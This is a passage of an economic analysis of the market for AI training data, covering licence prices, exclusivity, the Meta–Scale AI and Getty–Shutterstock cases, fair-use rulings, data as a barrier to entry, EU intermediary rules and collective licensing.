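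The Commission was more worried about Google and Fitbit. It approved that merger in December 2020 after Google promised that for ten years it would not use health data from European users' Fitbit devices for advertising and would store that data separately from its advertising data. When it announced the two decisions, the Commission gave no figure for how much the combined data would improve either company's service.

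That missing figure matters for the choice of remedy. The more health data would have improved Google's advertising, the more separation protects competitors, but the larger the gain it gives up. A licence like RealtyTrac's would have kept the gain and shared it, but it would also have sent people's heart rates and sleep records to more advertising companies. CoreLogic's data raised no comparable objection because most of them came from records that anyone could inspect at a county office.

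## Assessing the firms that supply training data to AI developers

At the end of 2026, AI developers buy training data from publishers with archives, platforms with a constant feed of new posts, firms that commission work from experts, brokers of companies' internal files, and marketplaces or collectives that license many owners' works together. The broker cases depended largely on exclusive contracts and on records that a newcomer could not rebuild. Only a minority of these suppliers have similar advantages.

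### What developers pay

Prices of archive licences vary widely across the 24 deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected for 2020 to 2025. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using its models. Microsoft paid the book publisher HarperCollins $5,000 per title, to be split equally with the author. The picture library Freepik licensed about 200 million images for roughly $6 million, or three cents each. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that OpenAI more recently signed deals with India's two largest newspaper groups that could be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year.

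Some of this money pays mainly for letting a model look up and quote articles when it answers a question, rather than for training. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, a podcast host who has logged 99 licensing deals, says that most of those announced in 2024 included training, while training is now the emphasis in 40–50%. These figures may overstate the decline, because a deal can include training without emphasizing it. Before using a fee as the price of training data, an investigator has to find out which rights it covers.

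The best-known platform feed is Reddit's, for which Google pays about $60 million a year. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) gives the same figure for Reddit's deal with OpenAI.

Commissioned data costs the expert's hourly rate plus the supplier's mark-up. Mercor's sales were running at about $450 million a year in September 2025. The annual licensing fees that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report for News Corp, Reddit, Dotdash Meredith, The New York Times and CuriosityStream add up to between $166 million and $181 million. Comparing these totals overstates Mercor's relative earnings, because Mercor has to pay its experts out of its sales, whereas Kelly describes licensing income as close to pure profit. The venture investor Tunguz, in *The harness is the new battleground*, puts the combined revenue of firms that sell recordings of experts or models working through tasks at roughly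 $10 billion, but he gives no breakdown, so this is only a rough indication of size.

Trade in companies' internal files is newer. SimpleClosure, which helps failed start-ups shut down, sells their code and workplace messages through a platform called Asset Hub. It has handled over 150 deals and expects to return more than $10 million to start-ups by the end of 2026, or roughly $67,000 per deal, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). TechSpot gives a range of $10,000 to $100,000 per company. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the files of Warmly, an AI start-up, but its founder declined, according to 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026). The same article reports that Protege, which helps companies prepare internal data for sale, handled at least $100 million of deals from January to mid-August 2026, up from about $30 million in the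 same period of 2025.

The largest known sale of this kind is Google's $10 million purchase of data from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. The data include about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, so Google is paying less than two cents per message. *Spirit Airlines data* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sale agreement also requires Google to pay for removing personal details. A bankruptcy judge approved the sale on November 17, after Google agreed to exclude medical and disciplinary records and to let an independent assessor check the result (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

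Marketplaces and collectives have the fewest published prices. SourceAudio, a music library, licensed millions of tracks to AI music companies for $10 million over several years. ProRata offers publishers a share of revenue from AI answers but, as far as Kelly knew, had not paid them as of September 2026.

### Are any of the sources exclusive?

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas classify three of their 24 deals as exclusive. Only one of the three is a data licence, which News Corp granted to OpenAI. The other two are Meta's purchase of 49% of the data supplier Scale AI and Salesforce's purchase of Informatica.

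News Corp's deal with OpenAI was probably never exclusive, although Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite it as an example of the higher price that exclusivity commands. News Corp's announcement of May 2024 called the agreement "historic" and "multi-year" but did not describe it as exclusive. Tobitt reports that News Corp has since signed a deal worth up to $50 million a year that lets Meta use its content in AI products. OpenAI's licence could still be exclusive if the two deals cover different titles or uses, but this is less likely. Meta may also be paying about as much per year as OpenAI, so OpenAI's price probably does not include a premium for exclusivity.

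The other two deals transferred ownership. Informatica makes software that connects a company's data systems, so its sale for about $8 billion did not give Salesforce an exclusive training dataset. Scale continued to offer its services to Meta's competitors. The list may therefore contain no exclusive data licences. Radsch, who is otherwise worried about competition, also reviewed the public information and found exclusivity between content suppliers and AI developers "extraordinarily rare". Neither review could cover confidential contracts, which may contain exclusivity clauses.

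Radsch argues that some deals have a similar effect without an exclusivity clause. After signing an agreement with Google, Reddit blocked other search engines' crawlers, leaving Google as the only search engine with access. Other publishers receive part of their payment as credits for a developer's models or cloud service, and may find it expensive to switch once they have built products on those services.

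Reddit's block denied rival search engines the data. Credits make a publisher a more loyal customer for AI services, but the publisher can still license its archive to another developer. An investigator looking for denial of data should therefore give more weight to the block than to the credits.

### Applying the five questions

The table applies the same five questions to each kind of supplier. "Inferred" marks answers that follow from how the business works rather than from a published contract or measurement.

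| Supplier | Is any source exclusive? | Are the sources complementary? | Is supply rival? | What does entry cost? | What can buyers use instead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed archives | Rarely, in public deals | News archives largely repeat each other; different kinds of text may add to each other (inferred) | No | High to build an archive, low to represent existing ones (inferred) | Other archives, open corpora, scraping |
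| Platform feeds | Each platform controls its own feed, but Reddit sells to at least two developers | Fresh posts add to older text (inferred) | No, once users have written the posts | Very high, because a newcomer needs users (inferred) | Developers' own users' data; scraping, if they can get past access controls |
| Commissioned expert data | Finished work often goes to one customer (inferred); experts can change supplier (inferred) | Different fields add to each other for a general model (inferred) | Yes, experts' hours | Moderate: recruitment and quality control (inferred) | Other suppliers, hiring experts directly, synthetic data |
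| Brokers of internal files | Every company's files are unique; resale rights are mostly unpublished | Yes within one company, judging by the Spirit contract; unknown between companies | No | Low for a firm that already deals with failing companies (inferred) | Buying directly from the company, developers' own files, simulated workplaces |
| Marketplaces and collectives | Usually not (inferred) | Depends on the members' works | No | Low for the technology, higher for signing up owners (inferred) | Separate licences, open corpora, scraping |

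The Spirit contract provides the best evidence that data from different systems are complementary. It requires Google's contractor to preserve "referential integrity" when removing personal details. If an employee becomes person 4,071 in the emails, she must also be person 4,071 in the chat messages, so that a model can follow one piece of work across systems. In an example from the article about Warmly, a support ticket records that an employee can't log in, a chat shows engineers working out the cause, an email contains the solution, and a code repository contains the repair. A buyer with only the ticket would see the problem but not how anyone solved it.

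However, a dataset with more kinds of records is not always worth more. Nick Heiner of Surge AI, a supplier that uses companies' data to build practice environments for AI agents, said that one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined, depending on how varied and deep the conversations are. No company has published a test comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives, so neither the contract nor Heiner's remark shows how much real data improves training.

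A supplier of practice environments may also have real economies of scope in aggregation. Surge needs company files, tasks for an agent to attempt, and a way to grade the results, and a developer may find it hard to assemble all three. In most other cases the developer combines the data itself, so the supplier loses this advantage. Even with practice environments, developers can bypass the supplier, as Google did when it outbid Mercor for the Spirit data. If the terms of sale had allowed it, Mercor could have sold copies to several developers and so afforded a higher bid than any one of them. Mercor's losing bid suggests that it did not expect many resales, although limits on reuse or a tight budget could also explain the result.

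SimpleClosure has a different advantage, which is that it can find data to sell cheaply because it already knows which start-ups are closing and handles their paperwork. This is an economy of scope in re-use, and a data broker without a shutdown business would have to spend more to find sellers. The advantage has not prevented competition, since its competitor Sunset also has a fast-growing business reselling data.

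A supplier could block a rival by bidding up the price of shared data, as in the entry model, if the data comes from experts' hours, but mostly not if it comes from archives and feeds. An investigator would need to know whether one supplier buys enough of the available hours in a specialty to raise pay for everyone, and whether its contracts stop experts from working elsewhere. A supplier with 60% of willing specialists worldwide in a rare disease might be able to block rivals this way, but one with 60% of the market for general fact-checking probably could not, since many other people can learn the work.

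### Meta and Scale AI

Scale AI organizes people to label data and write examples for AI developers. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, valuing Scale at about $29 billion. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. Scale said it would remain independent and protect its customers' data.

Several customers did not want to take the risk. Reuters reported that month that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties. Google had intended to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, equal to 23% of Scale's 2024 revenue of $870 million. Reuters also reported that Microsoft and xAI were looking to pull back. OpenAI was also winding down its work with Scale, but had started before the deal.

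The customers wanted to protect information about their orders as well as the finished data. A developer that orders 10,000 difficult chemistry problems reveals that its model is weak in chemistry and that it plans to fix this. If Meta learned of the order, it could adjust its own plans. Meta and Amazon had already been minor investors in Scale, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). Competitors seem to have tolerated these small stakes, so the size of Meta's new stake, together with Wang's move, probably drove them away.

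Scale's rivals grew. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025, five times its value in February. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note Mercor's reputation as a neutral supplier, or "Switzerland". Some of this growth came from rising demand for expert data rather than from customers leaving Scale. Surge had already overtaken Scale, with revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024. In July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, saying it had expanded too quickly.

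The customers' departure puts an upper limit on how much better Scale could have been than its rivals. Suppose Google valued the risk of exposing its plans at $30 million a year. Its departure would then mean that the extra value of Scale's data over the next-best supplier's, plus the cost of switching, was less than $30 million a year, or 15% of Google's planned spending. An investigator could obtain the real figure from a customer's internal papers.

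The case also shows why buying a supplier may be a poor way to deny data to rivals. Meta's purchase gave competitors a reason to leave Scale, but other suppliers could recruit similar experts and take the work. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that Meta's own new AI unit was using Surge and Mercor as well as Scale. The outcome might have been different if Scale had controlled a data source that nobody else could reproduce.

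### Getty Images and Shutterstock

The planned merger of Getty Images and Shutterstock, announced in January 2025, would have combined two archives that AI developers can use to train image and video models. Shutterstock had licensed its collection to Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple for $25–30 million per deal, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. It shared part of the income with contributors through a royalty fund.

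The US Department of Justice cleared the merger without conditions in 2025. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority objected only to the merger's effect on news, sport and entertainment pictures, not to its effect on the supply of pictures for AI training. When Getty dropped the deal, the case therefore left no precedent for treating that supply as a separate market.

The savings the companies expected also provide little evidence about AI. Each archive had already collected its pictures for designers and newspapers, and could license the same pictures to AI developers at little extra cost. Re-using the pictures in this way is an economy of scope, but neither company needed to merge to achieve it. A merger was also unlikely to improve the training data of a developer that could license both collections and combine them itself.

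A merger could still have raised the price that developers pay, as pooling does when data brokers hold overlapping datasets. Suppose either archive alone is worth $30 million to a developer and the two together are worth $45 million. Separate sellers can then charge $15 million each, or $30 million in total, while a merged company can charge $45 million.

Free alternatives reduce this harm but do not remove it. Suppose an open image collection is also worth $30 million to a developer on its own, $45 million with one paid archive added, and $50 million with both. Separate sellers can then charge $5 million each, while a merged company can charge $20 million. The merger costs the developer an additional $10 million, instead of $15 million without the open collection. Developers do have large open collections, including LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions, and cheap paid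 ones such as Freepik. An authority assessing the AI market would have to ask developers how much value Getty or Shutterstock would add to these.

### When developers can take data without buying them

A developer won't pay more for a licence than it would cost to get the data another way, including the legal risk. Court rulings change that risk, so they affect the bargaining power of archives and platforms.

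In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled in separate cases that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, though the judge in the Meta case said that such copying would often be illegal. The judge in the Anthropic case ruled that the company could lawfully scan and use books it had bought, but could not keep pirated copies in a library. Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book.

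If the ruling on purchased books holds up, a developer could buy a printed copy, which might cost $30 plus scanning, instead of paying $5,000 for a HarperCollins licence. The licence is then worth its price only if it adds something, such as clean files, permission to quote, or certainty that the author will not sue. The settlement is a poor guide to the price of training rights because it concerned how Anthropic obtained the books and required the company to delete the pirated files.

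A later appeals ruling shows that fair use has limits. In September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries from legal publisher Westlaw to train a competing search tool (The Rio Times, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so most developers can still argue for fair use. A developer takes a larger risk if it trains on a publisher's data to replace that publisher's product.

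Platforms can also rely on technical barriers. Tobitt reports that a judge refused to dismiss Reddit's case against the AI search company Perplexity, finding it plausible that Perplexity had conspired to bypass access controls and obtain Reddit's material through outside scrapers. The ruling does not establish that Perplexity did so. If courts punish bypassing a login screen but allow developers to scan books, owners of online feeds will have more bargaining power than owners of books that anyone can buy. That would give platforms a reason to require logins, and Reddit plans to test a site open only to logged-in users.

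Legal uncertainty also affects large and small developers differently. Radsch points out that large firms can afford to fight lawsuits and promise to protect their customers from copyright claims, while start-ups may need legal clarity before anyone will invest. A ruling that makes scraping riskier could therefore raise the price of archives for all developers but hurt start-ups most.

### Are data a barrier to entry?

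Korinek and Vipra argue that developers will soon run out of good public text, which will favor large technology companies with their own supply of emails, photos, videos and search queries. They cite a finding that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers. In their view, this gives independent developers a reason to ally with a large platform.

Some evidence suggests that new developers can catch up with established ones. By November 2024, sixteen developers had built models that outperformed the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. However, xAI had a close relationship with the social network X, so its success shows that a newcomer with a lot of money and access to a platform can enter the market, but does not show that data are unimportant.

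Radsch is concerned with how a large platform can use each kind of data it holds to improve the rest. Such a platform has its own users' data, licenses other companies' data, collects public data and generates synthetic data. If a model attracts more users, their questions and corrections provide data for improving the next model. Rivals cannot buy this feedback, because the platform has no reason to sell it.

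Radsch's strongest example is Google, whose search engine handles more than 85% of searches in many countries. She argues that publishers can't refuse to let Google use their content for its AI answers without risking their place in its search results. Other developers have to pay for content or scrape it, while Google can rely on publishers' need for traffic. This advantage comes from control of search rather than from economies of scope in aggregation, although the extra data would strengthen any such economies that Google has.

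In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, Abbott and Marar take the opposite view, arguing that developers can get data from open collections, brokers and licences, that more data bring diminishing returns, and that better algorithms often matter more. Their best evidence is that Google's Gemini chatbot had a market share of 14.6% in December 2025, compared with 61.3% for OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had started without a search engine or a social network. If exclusive user data were decisive, Google should have led from the beginning.

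This shows that Google's data did not guarantee success, but they may still have given it an advantage. OpenAI had an early lead with the public and almost $14 billion from Microsoft, and might have grown even faster with Google's data. Much of the market entry that Abbott and Marar describe also happened when developers could scrape the web with fewer restrictions. A challenger starting now would face more blocked sites and lawsuits.

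One of their examples supports the case for economies of scope. They write that a facial recognition system for a large American city would be more accurate if it learned from 100,000 diverse faces than from a million faces of one gender or race. They use this to argue that quality matters more than quantity, which weakens the case that scale is a barrier. But if variety is valuable, a firm with access to many kinds of data has an advantage over a firm with one. Whether this advantage is a barrier depends on how easily the second firm can buy or collect the other kinds.

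The two sides agree about synthetic data more than their conclusions suggest. Korinek and Vipra expect synthetic data to replace part of the real data that developers need. Radsch calls them a by-product of real data, because a model has to learn from real data before it can generate good synthetic data. Abbott and Marar accept that synthetic data have the same flaws as the sample they come from and cannot completely replace it. How useful synthetic data are to a challenger therefore depends on its access to a good model. It can use a model whose weights are free to download, if the licence permits this, but the resulting data may be worse than what the leading developers can generate with their own models.

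For data that suppliers sell, the evidence favors Abbott and Marar. Public licences are rarely exclusive, and the five annual fees added up earlier total less than $200 million. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and costs have risen quickly since. Licences at these prices would be a serious obstacle for a small developer, but not for one that can afford to train a leading model. However, suppliers might charge a newcomer more or refuse to deal with it.

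Radsch has the better argument about data that nobody sells, because a challenger can't license the questions people ask Google or the corrections they make to ChatGPT's answers. But she concludes that access to third-party data is unlikely to be decisive as long as it remains non-exclusive, so the disagreement about licensed archives is narrower than it first appears. The main open question is how much private user data improve a model that has already learned from everything developers can buy or collect, and none of these three works measures that.

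### Rules on neutral intermediaries

Scale's customers left because it was no longer neutral. The European Union tries to prevent such conflicts of interest through the Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023. A company that connects data holders with data users must register with the authorities and run this service through a separate legal entity. It can't use the data for its own purposes or make its terms depend on whether a customer buys its other services.

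Most of the suppliers in this section fall outside these rules. The Act excludes firms that obtain data, add substantial value to them and license the result without creating a direct commercial relationship between the holder and the user, which describes most aggregators. It also excludes services that mainly handle copyrighted works, such as collective licensing for newspapers. The Act covers a marketplace where factories offer sensor readings to AI developers, but not a firm that buys the same readings, combines them and sells the finished dataset, even though that firm has more opportunity to favor its own products.

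In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax the regime. Registration would become voluntary, and an intermediary could keep its data service functionally separate, for example with its own staff and systems, instead of running it through a separate legal entity. This would let it share more costs between services. If a separate entity cost $2 million a year in duplicated management and functional separation cost $0.5 million, the intermediary would save $1.5 million a year. But its customers would have to trust an internal barrier that they can't easily inspect, and Google's reaction to the Scale deal suggests that some large customers would not, even if the barrier met the legal requirements.

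### What collective licences change

Under a collective licence, many owners offer their works on common terms. RSL, for example, includes a standard for websites to state their conditions for AI use in a form that crawlers can read, and an organization that can negotiate for its members. A collective mainly reduces the cost of clearing rights. If ten developers each negotiate with 1,000 publishers, they need 10,000 contracts. With a collective, they need 1,010, one for each publisher and each developer. At $5,000 per contract, the total cost falls from $50 million to about $5 million.

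This can help challengers on both sides of the market. A new developer would otherwise have to spend $5 million on negotiation before paying for any data, and a large developer might not bother to negotiate with a small publisher. Radsch finds that confidentiality clauses stop publishers from comparing terms, so a common price also gives them information they now lack. Every developer can license the same collection and benefit from any gain from combining the members' works, so economies of scope remain but no longer favor the developer with the most resources for negotiation.

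Publishers that sell their archives through a collective may stop competing with each other. Suppose one news archive would raise a developer's profit by $10 million, any two by $13 million, and all three by $14 million. If the publishers sell separately, each can charge only the $1 million its archive adds to the other two, so the developer pays $3 million. A collective that refused to sell the archives separately could charge up to $14 million. Publishers might reply that they need to bargain together because they face a few very powerful buyers, but a small developer would pay the higher price too.

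Music licensing offers one way to limit this danger. In 1979 the US Supreme Court declined to treat a blanket music licence as automatically illegal price fixing, noting that composers remained free to license their songs individually. If publishers kept the same freedom, a developer could reject the collective's price and approach members one by one. This freedom protects the developer only if members actually make separate offers, so an investigator should look for completed individual deals as well as the right to make them.

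A collective also needs a way to exclude developers that don't pay. Cloudflare, which routes about a fifth of web traffic, now blocks AI crawlers by default, so even a small site can refuse access without building its own defences. The collective can negotiate a price if blocking works. But if developers can evade it and the courts let them, the licence offers little more than the convenience of clean files, and the collective's market share matters much less.
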